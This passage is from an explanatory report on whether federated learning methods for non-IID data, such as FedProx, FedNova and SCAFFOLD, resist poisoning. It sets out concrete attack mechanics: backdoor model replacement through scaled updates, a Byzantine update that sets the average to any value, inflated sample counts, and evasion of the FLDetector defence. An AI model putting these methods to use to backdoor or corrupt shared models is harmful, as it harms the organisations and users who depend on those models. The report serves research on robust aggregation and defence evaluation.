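# Do federated learning methods designed for non-IID data also resist poisoning?

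## Federated averaging, non-IID data and poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the copies. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google uses the technique for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction. Clients' data usually differ, which slows training and makes it less stable. Some clients may also try to corrupt the shared model, which is known as poisoning.

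FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD are designed for non-IID data, but they do not guarantee resistance to poisoning. Under all three, the server still takes a weighted average of what clients send, so a single client that sends an arbitrary update can move the average anywhere. If an experiment finds that an attack is weaker under one of these methods, the resistance is accidental and may disappear with another attack or dataset.

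### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random set of clients and broadcasts the current global model to them. Each chosen client then runs stochastic gradient descent from that model: it takes a small batch of its own examples, computes which small change to the parameters would lower the error on that batch, makes the change and goes on to the next batch. A client with 600 examples that passes through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 of these local steps. It then returns its trained model, and the server averages the returned models:

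$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the model that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. Since the weights add up to one, the same rule also reads

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=w^k_{t+1}-w_t$$

A client's update $\Delta_k$ is the model it sends back minus the global model it received. The aggregation rule is the server's formula for turning updates into the next global model. Federated averaging weights each update by the client's share of the examples. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates to one parameter are +2, +1 and −1, the parameter changes by 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1.

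Local steps reduce communication, which is the scarce resource when clients are phones. McMahan and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with the examples shuffled and split evenly among 100 clients. Reaching 99% accuracy took 626 rounds with one local step per round, but only 20 rounds with 300 local steps.

### Non-IID data and client drift

Most of that reduction in rounds disappeared when the clients' data differed. McMahan and colleagues also sorted the examples by digit and distributed them so that most clients had examples of only two digits. On this split, taking 300 local steps per round instead of one reduced the number of rounds from 483 to 229. Taking five steps per round, each computed on a client's whole dataset, required 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as taking one.

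Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients when each client's dataset looks like a random draw from the combined data, and non-IID when client datasets follow different distributions. *Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera, 2025) distinguishes skew in the labels (a client sees only some classes), in the features (for example, hospitals use different scanners) and in the quantity of data.

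Experimenters commonly create label skew by drawing each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. A parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are. With ten classes and 500 images per client, the chance that two images picked at random from the same client belong to the same class averages (α + 1)/(10α + 1). At α = 100 that is just over 10%, and each client holds close to 50 images of every class. At α = 0.5, the setting in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), it is 25%, the same as for a client with four equally common classes. At α = 0.1 it is 55%, and one or two classes usually dominate a client's data. As α approaches zero, every client ends up with a single class.

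The meaning of α varies between papers, though. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, multiply α by a list of class shares that sums to one, so with ten equally common classes their α = 1 produces the same mixes as α = 0.1 in the recipe above. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) splits each class among the clients instead of drawing a mix for each client, which also gives clients unequal amounts of data. Strong skew lowers accuracy whichever recipe is used. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg's accuracy was 30.1% in the most skewed settings, against 86.0% for training on pooled data.

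Part of the damage comes from client drift, the movement of local models towards their own optima during several local steps on non-IID data. It can occur even in a model with one parameter $x$. Two honest clients hold equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is ½(x − 10)², which is lowest at 10. Client B's loss is 4.5x², which is lowest at 0 and nine times as steep. The average of the two losses is lowest at x = 1, so training should end there. With a step size of 0.1 and one local step per round, FedAvg settles at 1. With three local steps it settles at 2.13, with ten at 3.94, and with very many at 5, halfway between the clients' own optima. Client B gets close to its optimum after a step or two and then barely moves, while client A keeps moving towards 10.

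*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes the same mechanism for two clients and three local steps. It also shows that drift persists even when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients exactly. A separate bias arises when clients do unequal amounts of work. A client with more data or faster hardware may take more local steps, which gives its update more influence on the global model. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves for a simple family of quadratic losses that FedAvg converges to an average of the clients' optima weighted by their step counts, and that this average can be arbitrarily far from the intended solution.

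This report examines three methods that address these problems. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's loss, based on the squared distance between the local and global models, to keep local training closer to the global model. FedNova divides each client's update by the client's number of local steps before the server averages the updates. SCAFFOLD corrects every local step using an estimate of how the client's update direction differs from the average across all clients.

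### Poisoning and the three attackers

All the clients in the drift example were honest. In a poisoning attack, a client deliberately tries to corrupt the global model. Attacks differ in what the client tampers with.

In data poisoning, the client follows the training procedure on corrupted data or labels. One form of label flipping, described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in their systematisation, *SoK*, reverses the order of the classes, so that among the ten digits every 1 becomes an 8 and every 0 a 9. In model poisoning, the client sends an update of its own making, regardless of its data, such as random noise or an honest update with its sign reversed and its size multiplied. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, call model poisoning strictly stronger. A client that can send any update can also send the one that poisoned data would have produced.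 Many practical attacks combine the two. The client trains on poisoned data and then enlarges the resulting update so that it still has an effect after averaging.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor makes the model assign the attacker's chosen label to inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, while it classifies other inputs normally. Accuracy on ordinary test data can reveal a successful untargeted attack but may not reveal a backdoor, so experimenters also report an attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's label.

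For judging FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD, it helps to keep three attackers apart, because each method touches them at different points.

A data poisoner trains on poisoned data with unmodified software, so FedProx's penalty and SCAFFOLD's correction affect its training as they do any other client's. If methods designed to reduce client drift happen to weaken any attack, it is most likely this one.

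The model poisoner sends arbitrary updates without computing the loss, so a penalty in the client's loss function cannot restrain it. Theorists call the worst case a Byzantine client, which may send anything. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that such a client may know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and may collude with others.

The misreporter lies about the figures or correction terms that accompany an update. According to Arazzi and colleagues, FedAvg and FedProx typically weight clients by sample count, FedNova also needs step counts, and SCAFFOLD needs correction terms. The server has no effective way to check a declared sample count because the data are private, and *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a "weight attack" that exploits this. If, among the three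 clients above, the one with 100 examples claims 9,100, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91, and the parameter moves by +1.79 instead of −0.1. A server that inspected only the updates would find nothing odd, because all three are unchanged. With SCAFFOLD, a false correction term can also affect other clients' training, since they use the shared correction. *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (2024) describes a backdoor attack that exploits this mechanism and can cause honest clients to contribute to the attack.

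The share of clients an attacker controls also matters, and assumptions about it vary widely. Mozaffari and colleagues contrast attackers who take over real devices, usually less than 1% of all clients, with attackers who register fake clients and may control more than 10%. Some researchers assume an attacker controls 25% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that for Gboard, which has about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million phones.

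### Two meanings of "robust"

Robustness means different things in papers on drift and papers on poisoning, so it is easy to credit a method with a defence it wasn't designed to provide. In papers on drift, a method is robust if training stays stable and accurate when honest clients differ, while in papers on poisoning it is robust if malicious clients can have only a bounded effect on the result.

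The FedProx paper, *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018), uses "robust" to mean stable training. It reports "more robust convergence than FedAvg" and "improved robustness and stability for optimization in heterogeneous federated networks". The evidence is an average gain of 22 percentage points in test accuracy in highly heterogeneous settings, where clients' data differed and some clients were too slow to finish their work, but none was an attacker. McMahan and colleagues likewise called FedAvg robust to non-IID data, in a paper that excluded clients that "send corrupted updates" from its scope. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) still uses the word this way, assessing the robustness of algorithms by splitting medical images among clients with α = 0.5.

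For the other sense, Yin and colleagues give a precise standard. They first dispose of a trivial solution: a server that always outputs zero is immune to attack and learns nothing. A useful rule must therefore limit the attackers and still learn from everyone else. Let there be $m$ clients with $n$ examples each, and let a share $q$ of the clients be Byzantine. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

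$$\frac{q}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The right-hand term is the statistical error from having finite data. The left-hand term is the unavoidable error caused by the attackers, and it stays finite however extreme the vectors they send. Yin and colleagues proved that a trimmed mean achieves an error of this order, but their proof assumes that all clients draw data from the same distribution, which does not hold in the non-IID setting. Proofs for differing data came later, and work on them continues, for example in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

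Averaging cannot meet any standard of this kind, because no linear combination of client vectors tolerates even one Byzantine client, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). Robust aggregation rules therefore replace or modify the average, aiming to keep the output near the honest clients' average when some clients are Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, Yin and colleagues analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) tested norm clipping against backdoors. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying each rule to five clients whose updates to a single parameter are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, the last from an attacker.

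| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds the updates and divides by their number. | 21.6 |
| Krum | Keeps only the update with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f the number of Byzantine clients it allows for (here 1). | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes, for each parameter separately, the median of the clients' values. | 2 |
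| Trimmed mean | Drops, for each parameter separately, a fixed share of the largest and smallest values (here one of each) and averages the rest. | 2.33 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks every update longer than a limit (here 5) to that limit, then averages. | 2.6 |

An attacker who sends an extreme value such as 100 is easy to stop, but one who knows the aggregation rule can send a subtler update. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) reports that updates crafted to push the aggregate opposite to the direction it would move without an attack raised error rates under methods that researchers had claimed were robust to Byzantine failures.

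Defenses against poisoning can also limit what the model learns from clients whose data differs from the rest. On a non-IID split of CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging and 46.9% for Krum, a defense that keeps only one client's update per round. On non-IID data, that client may have seen few of the classes. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%.

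## How resistance to poisoning is measured

Krum has low accuracy on skewed data even when nobody attacks. A fair measure of resistance has to separate this loss of accuracy from the damage an attacker does. None of the usual measures does this alone, and a method with no resistance to poisoning can score well on most of them.

### Clean accuracy and accuracy lost

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. It suits untargeted attacks by any of the three attackers, but it can miss a backdoor entirely. In *LiBRA*, Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 model by plain averaging while some clients planted a one-pixel trigger. The model classified 82.8% of ordinary images correctly, but the attack succeeded on 99.9% of triggered images. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found the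 same pattern in models for engine maintenance and warned that monitoring based only on clean data cannot detect such attacks.

Accuracy lost to the attack is the clean accuracy of a run without attackers minus that of a run with them. Both runs must use the same method, or the difference also includes any accuracy lost to the defence itself. This seems to happen in the benchmark *ATR-Bench* (2025), which lists a loss of 21.39 points for a median-based defence on CIFAR-10. That is exactly the gap between the 67.16% that FedProx reached without an attack and the 45.77% that the defence reached under attack.

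A small drop in accuracy can also mean that accuracy was already low before the attack. On non-IID CIFAR-10, Krum's accuracy without an attack is 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. If an attack lowered plain averaging's accuracy by 30 points and Krum's not at all, plain averaging would still be more accurate. Papers therefore need to report accuracy both with and without the attack, and preferably for each client too. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) reports that clients whose data resemble the compromised clients' data are more likely to end up with the backdoor, and an average over all clients can hide this.

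### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is suited to measuring backdoors, whether the attacker planted them through poisoned data or a crafted update. The triggered test inputs used to calculate it should exclude those that already belong to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to predict.

Excluding target-class images matters because even a clean model assigns most of them to the target class. Suppose a clean model is 90% accurate on 10,000 test images, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. If an experimenter adds the trigger to every image, the model ignores it because it never learned it. The model correctly assigns 900 target-class images to the target class and wrongly assigns 100 of the other 9,000 to it. The measured attack success rate is therefore 10% if all images are counted, but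 about 1.1% if target-class images are excluded.

| Model | Rate with target-class images counted | Rate with them excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, 90% accurate | 1,000 of 10,000 = 10% | 100 of 9,000 = 1.1% |
| Collapsed, always answers the target class | 100% | 100% |
| Collapsed, always answers another class | 0% | 0% |

Neither score shows whether there is a backdoor. The model that always predicts the target class has an ASR of 100% even though it never learned the attack. Under one class-masking rule, ASR similarly approaches 100% as accuracy collapses. The model that always predicts another class is useless, yet its ASR of 0% makes it look perfectly resistant. Running the same images without the trigger is a simple control. A backdoor raises the rate of target-class predictions only when the trigger is present, but in all three rows above the rate is the same with and without it. Clean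 accuracy then distinguishes the sound model from the collapsed ones.

The 10% floor appears in published results. In experiments by Tijani and colleagues, Krum admitted no attacker in the last ten rounds of any run, yet the reported attack success under the one-pixel trigger was between 9.9% and 10.9%, a level they call the chance floor. One of those models was 71.4% accurate. If its errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes, its attack success would be about 3.2% with target-class images left out and 10% with them counted, so Tijani and colleagues probably counted them.

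Other papers use different denominators. *STAR-FL* (2026) counts only triggered images of a single base class, for example dogs that the attacker wants the model to classify as horses. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection, counts triggered attack traffic that the model classifies as normal. Its baseline is therefore the share of attacks that the detector would miss anyway, which could be far from 1.1%. *FL-PBM* (2026) uses the proportion of triggered inputs "misclassified into the target class". If the denominator includes target-class images, which cannot be misclassified into their own class, a perfect backdoor on ten equal classes scores 90%. These different denominators alone make success rates hard to compare across papers.

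A model can also have a low ASR because it learned poorly. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested backdoors in intrusion detection on three datasets. On one of them, plain averaging had an ASR of 0.33, while every defence had an ASR of about 1.0. Judged by ASR alone, the undefended system would look safest, but Tusar and Sazid attribute its low figure to a weaker classifier, "not robustness". To avoid such cases, Tijani and colleagues compare defences only where the attack exceeds 40% success under plain averaging and the averaged model still reaches 40% clean accuracy. Eleven of their twelve configurations met both conditions. The twelfth did not, because the attack reached only 29.1% success without a defence.

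### How long a backdoor lasts

Some attackers take part only briefly, for example because the server samples their phone once, so it matters how long the backdoor survives after they leave. To measure this, experimenters can stop the attack at a set round, continue training with honest clients and count the rounds until ASR falls below a chosen level, say 50%. If ASR is 95% when the attack stops, 60% after 20 more rounds and 45% after 30, the backdoor has lasted between 20 and 30 rounds. Attack designers pursue durability as a separate goal, as the title of *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) indicates.

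How long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves depends on how much the honest clients are still changing the model. Late in training their updates are small and overwrite little, so a backdoor planted then may persist under almost any method. A method that learns slowly can preserve a backdoor for the same reason. Methods can be compared fairly only if the attacker leaves at the same stage of learning and the backdoor starts with a similar success rate under each.

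### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest share of Byzantine clients that can move the aggregate without limit. Unlike the other measures, it can be derived from the aggregation rule without an experiment. With five equally weighted clients, the breakdown point is one in five for a plain average, two in five for a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, and three in five for the median.

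The breakdown point suits only attackers who send arbitrary updates. A data poisoner who trains normally seldom produces an enormous update, so a low breakdown point overstates what that attacker can do. For a client that misreports its sample count, the measure understates the threat. In the earlier example, the client that inflated its count had an update of +2. However many examples it claims, it can pull the parameter no further than +2, so the movement is bounded even though that one client decides the result.

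The share of Byzantine clients also has to stay within the tolerated limit in every round, and it varies between rounds because the server usually samples clients. Suppose 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients per round. In about 3% of rounds, at least five will be Byzantine, which is enough to break the median. A single Byzantine client can break a plain average, and even if only 1% of the population is Byzantine, almost 10% of rounds will include one.

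Damage below the breakdown point is finite but can still be severe. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) trained CIFAR-10 models on ten clients with α = 0.3, some of which sent small perturbations that stayed within the honest clients' spread. It takes five attackers to break the median of ten values, but with four, accuracy under the median was already down to 31.8%. With three attackers, accuracy was 49.2% under the median and 68.1% under plain averaging, even though a single client can break plain averaging.

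### What fifty defence papers tested

Good measures help little if the experiment is too easy. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the experimental set-ups of 50 papers that propose defences. Their later paper, *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), extended the analysis to six pitfalls and re-tested three defences to see how much the choice of set-up matters. The retests below used a trimmed mean, except in the fifth row, where the server took a plain average.

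| Choice in the set-up | How common among the 50 papers | What the retests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Only MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits | About 30% | With 20% attackers, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| IID client data | About 50% | On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy under attack was 80% at α = 0.5 and 59% at α = 0.1 |
| One local step per round, which learns slowly | About 40% | Accuracy under attack was the same or higher when clients took several local steps |
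| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% | A stronger optimised attack lowered the 59% above to 51% |
| No test with very many clients, few of them sampled per round | About 76% | On a language task with some 300,000 clients, an attack that worked with 20% attackers had no effect below 2% |
| No results per client | About 96% | Accuracy differed widely between clients |

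Most of these choices make a defence look stronger than it is. In the second row, for instance, accuracy without an attack was 88% on the milder split (α = 0.5) and 86% on the more skewed one (α = 0.1), but the attack lowered it by 8 points on the first and 27 on the second. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates lie further apart when clients' data differ more, which makes a malicious update harder to detect. Half of the papers used IID data, so their experiments could not have shown this effect.

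Slow learning, by contrast, exaggerates the need for a defence. Very large attacker shares can do the same. The plain average in the fifth row has no protection, yet it was unharmed at the shares a real attacker might control. Attack papers also have faults, including bugs that the benchmark suite *BackFed* found in published attack code, which inflate reported success.

### Four tests for accidental resistance

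If an attack does less damage under FedProx than under FedAvg, the following questions help to decide whether the difference comes from the method itself or from the particular experiment.

1. Does the method's stated aim, or a theorem about it, cover attackers?
2. Does its ranking against other methods hold across datasets, values of α and attacker shares?
3. Does the resistance survive an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the method?
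4. Does it remain once clean accuracy and learning speed are matched?

Only a "yes" to the first question makes resistance designed. The other three show how far anyone can rely on resistance of either kind.

A theorem that covers attackers states how many it allows and what it assumes about the honest clients, so a theorem about convergence among honest clients alone doesn't count. Krum's guarantee, as described by Tijani and colleagues, requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers. It therefore allows at most three attackers among ten clients. It also assumes that honest updates follow a single distribution.

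Tijani and colleagues prove a result that replaces this assumption with one about distances, and it shows what non-IID data do to the guarantee. Suppose that no two honest updates are further apart than Δ, and that every malicious update is at least (1 + γ)Δ from every honest one. With ten clients and two attackers, Krum scores each client by the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. An honest client scores at most 6Δ², because it has enough honest neighbours to fill all six places. An attacker has one accomplice, so at least five of its six neighbours are honest, and it scores at least 5(1 + γ)²Δ². Krum picks the lowest score, so it rejects both attackers whenever

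$$5(1+\gamma)^2>6,\qquad\text{that is, }\gamma>0.095$$

For the theorem to apply, malicious updates need to lie only about 10% further from the honest ones than the honest ones lie from each other. When client data differ strongly, the distance between honest updates (Δ) grows, and an attacker can do damage while staying within it. A theorem that guarantees resistance to attackers may therefore not apply when the data are non-IID.

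The ranking of methods often changes from one test to another, even between two attacks on the same data. In Al-Masri's experiments with three attackers among ten clients, plain averaging reached 68.1% accuracy under the stealthy attack and Multi-Krum 38.7%. When the attackers sent large random noise instead, plain averaging fell to 9.4%, no better than guessing among ten classes, and Multi-Krum reached 72.6%. A paper that tested only one attack could have found either method more robust.

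The dataset and the skew parameter α matter as much. Tusar and Sazid compared plain averaging with FLTrust, a defence that weights clients by how well their updates agree with one the server computes on a small trusted dataset. FLTrust lowered the ASR of a strong trigger from 0.999 to 0.586 on one intrusion dataset but made no significant difference on another. When they varied the skew with a weaker trigger, FLTrust had a lower ASR than plain averaging at α = 0.1 (0.86 against 1.00) but a higher one at α = 0.3 (0.99 against 0.92). Some of this variation is noise. A pilot with three random seeds had suggested a large, significant gap between two defences, but the result did not hold up with six. A difference of a few points between FedAvg and FedProx in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one resists poisoning better than the other.

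An adaptive attack is the hardest test for accidental resistance, because nobody designed the method to withstand one. Even defences designed to stop poisoning can fail it. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from recent changes in the global model, then removes clients whose actual updates repeatedly deviate from the prediction. Khan and colleagues had malicious clients compute the same prediction and add a perturbation about as large as the usual prediction error. Some attackers escaped detection in all but one of the combinations they tried. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, FLDetector caught none of the attackers, though it had also missed clients with merely noisy data on that dataset.

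A defence that withstands one attack designed to evade it may still fail against another. Tusar and Sazid built a defence that compares the internal representations of clients' models with those of a trusted model, and tested it against an attacker that tries to keep its model's representations looking normal. This attacker did no better than the ordinary one, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.39 compared with 0.40. But doubling the trigger's strength raised ASR to about 1.0, with or without a defence. An attacker who knows the system would choose the stronger trigger, unless something else limits its strength.

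Faster training is the most likely reason a method designed for non-IID data would be wrongly credited with resisting poisoning, since these methods make training faster and steadier. An earlier experiment on MNIST with one local step per round ran for 2,000 rounds, and an attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used the same aggregation rule with several local steps per round and better tuning. They reached 98.7% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96.7%. They conclude that fast training leaves the attacker less time. This is a real benefit, but any change that speeds up training would provide it, so it isn't evidence that a drift correction filters out malicious updates.

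Slow learning can make a method seem more resistant than it is. A method that holds clients close to the global model may learn a backdoor more slowly only because it learns everything more slowly, and its ASR after a fixed number of rounds will then be low. To avoid this, experimenters can tune each method without attackers until all reach similar clean accuracy in a similar number of rounds, and then introduce the attack. If no tuning achieves that, they can compare ASR at the point where each model reaches the same clean accuracy.

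Final-round accuracy is a poor basis for comparing methods, because accuracy under attack can swing widely from round to round. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) instead compares the area under the learning curve, which is steadier because it covers all of training. On that measure, its screening method beat FedAvg by 0.134 at α = 0.5 and by 0.082 at α = 0.1, averaged over five paired runs. But the area is also higher for methods that learn quickly, whether or not there is an attack, so a fair comparison would use how much area each method loses relative to its own attack-free run.

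## What a weighted average can and cannot withstand

FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD all combine client updates with a weighted average, and how much damage an attacker can do to that average depends on what it can send. A client that sends arbitrary numbers can determine the outcome of a round. A client that follows the training procedure but uses wrongly labelled data does limited damage. When data are distributed very unevenly across clients, a plain average can withstand this second attack better than aggregation rules designed to stop attackers.

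### One client can choose the result

Blanchard and colleagues' proof that no linear combination tolerates a Byzantine client needs only a line of algebra. Suppose the server computes

$$F=\lambda_1V_1+\dots+\lambda_nV_n$$

where $V_k$ is the vector from client $k$ and the coefficients $\lambda_k$ are fixed non-zero numbers. Client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

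$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{k<n}\lambda_kV_k\Big)$$

The honest terms cancel, which leaves $F=U$. The attacker can choose any $U$, so it can move the result arbitrarily far.

With ten equally weighted clients, every coefficient is 1/10, and the attacker sends $10U-(V_1+\dots+V_9)$ to make the average equal $U$. If the nine honest clients each send +1 for some parameter and the attacker wants an average of −5, it sends −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5.

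The proof uses the honest vectors only as a sum to subtract, so it holds however the clients computed them. No change to local training can therefore block the attack, and the defence has to change what the server does. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) makes the simplest such change, replacing the average with a robust rule while keeping FedAvg's client sampling and local steps.

To hit $U$ exactly, the attacker has to know what everyone else sends. Model replacement gets close without that knowledge. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and sends the update $(X-w_t)/p$, where $w_t$ is the current global model and $p$ is the attacker's share of the total weight. With ten equally weighted clients, this means magnifying its update tenfold. Averaging multiplies the update by $p$, so the new global model is $X$ plus the honest clients' weighted updates. Late in training those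 updates are small, so the global model ends up near $X$.

An attacker who only wants to wreck the model can use a much cruder attack. Against plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues multiplied malicious updates by an arbitrarily large constant, such as 10²⁰. One such update ruins the model as soon as the server selects the client that sends it.

### False sample counts

An update ten times as large as the others is easy to notice, but a client can have the same influence on the average with an ordinary-looking update by overstating how much data it has.

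Take ten clients with 1,000 examples each. One of them declares 91,000. The declared total rises from 10,000 to 100,000, and that client now has 91% of the weight, while each honest client has 1%. In general, if the other clients declare $N$ examples between them, a client that wants a share $p$ of the weight has to declare

$$n'=\frac{p}{1-p}\,N$$

A share of 99% would take 891,000 declared examples. The lie costs nothing, because the client doesn't need to own or process the data.

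A false count alone cannot push the average beyond the updates that clients sent. But it can give an attacker more weight, so that model replacement requires less magnification. An attacker with 10% of the weight has to magnify its update by 10, while one with 91% has to magnify it by only 1.1. A server that clips long updates but still weights them by declared counts would barely hinder this combined attack.

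In one of the two versions of the weight attack in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, the attackers have much less data than regular clients but claim to have about as much, so a check for implausible counts would not catch them.

The obvious remedy is to cap the number of examples any client can count for. A cap of 2,000 reduces the liar's weight from 91% to 2,000/11,000, or 18%, and a cap of 1,000 returns it to 10%. But a cap also reduces the influence of honest clients with a lot of data. When data are non-IID, such a client may hold most of the examples of some class, and the global model will learn that class less well. The strictest option, giving every client equal weight, makes lying about counts pointless, but the model then no longer fits the pooled data.

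The best evidence on limits concerns how much poisoned data a client trains on, which is different from the count it declares. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that training on more examples with flipped labels makes a client's update larger in magnitude and more harmful. Their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10 used 50,000 flipped examples, when the average honest client had about 50. With at most 1% of clients compromised, damage on CIFAR-10 and the handwriting dataset FEMNIST was negligible even when poisoned datasets were 1,000 times the average size. They therefore recommend limiting the size of each client's dataset as a low-overhead defence against untargeted data poisoning.

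Such a limit works only if the client's software enforces it. An attacker who has replaced the software can declare a permitted count and send any update. The server also has to trust the step counts that clients report in FedNova.

### Why flipped labels do limited damage

Wrong labels cannot produce an update of unlimited size. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to prove that plain averaging has some resistance to wrong labels.

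In their setting, each client computes one gradient per round at the current global model, smooths it with its earlier gradients (momentum) and sends the result. A share δ of clients has wrong labels but otherwise follows the procedure. Let $\nabla f$ be the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, and let $A$ be the furthest that a poisoned client's gradient can lie from it. Leaving momentum and random sampling aside, if $\tilde g$ is the average of the poisoned gradients, the server computes

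$$\bar g=(1-\delta)\nabla f+\delta\tilde g=\nabla f+\delta(\tilde g-\nabla f)$$

and so

$$\|\bar g-\nabla f\|\le\delta A$$

The server's direction is therefore off by at most $\delta A$ in any round. While the true gradient is longer than that, training still makes progress. In the theorem, error is the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over all rounds. It is of order $\delta^2A^2$, the error floor, plus terms that shrink as training goes on. The floor is of order 0.01$A^2$ with 10% of clients poisoned and 0.16$A^2$ with 40%. For a Byzantine client $A$ is infinite, so the theorem doesn't contradict Blanchard and colleagues' result.

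Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is finite for softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. For each example and class, the gradient is the example's feature vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others). That difference lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label is, so flipping a label can reverse the gradient but can't make it arbitrarily long. They don't prove the same for neural networks, but $A$ stayed bounded when they trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

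Robust rules have a different kind of error floor, which depends on ξ, the furthest an honest client's gradient can be from the average of all honest clients' gradients. When data are non-IID, ξ is large, and a rule that discards outliers also discards honest clients.

#### What no server can avoid

A server that doesn't know which clients are honest cannot avoid some error. Suppose ten clients have equally steep, bowl-shaped losses, nine lowest at 0 and the tenth lowest at $d$. The tenth client may be honest and have different data, or it may be malicious.

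- The tenth client has flipped labels, and the honest optimum is 0.
- The tenth client is honest but has unusual data. One of the other nine has flipped labels and happens to look like the remaining eight, so the honest optimum is $d/9$.

The server receives the same ten gradients either way, so it must give the same answer.

| Answer | Error if the tenth client is poisoned | Error if the tenth client is honest |
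|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two optima, 0.056$d$ | 0.056$d$ | 0.056$d$ |
| Plain average, 0.1$d$ | 0.1$d$ | 0.011$d$ |
| Median, 0 | 0 | 0.111$d$ |

The median is perfect if the odd client is an attacker, but its worst error is slightly larger than the average's.

Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. No method that treats clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of

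$$\delta^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}$$

The smaller of the two distances sets the limit because the deception works only if the odd client could plausibly be either poisoned or honest, which requires it to be within both $A$ and ξ. When $A$ is no larger than ξ, the limit is of order $\delta^2A^2$. Plain averaging reaches this limit, so no other method can improve on plain averaging by more than a constant factor.

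#### When the two distances are comparable

For softmax regression, one formula gives an upper bound on both distances: $2\sqrt K\,m$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $m$ is the length of the longest average feature vector of any client. With IID data, honest gradients nearly agree, so ξ is far below this bound while $A$ need not be. At the other extreme, each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. Peng and colleagues show that ξ is then at least

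$$\Big(1-\frac1R\Big)\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)m$$

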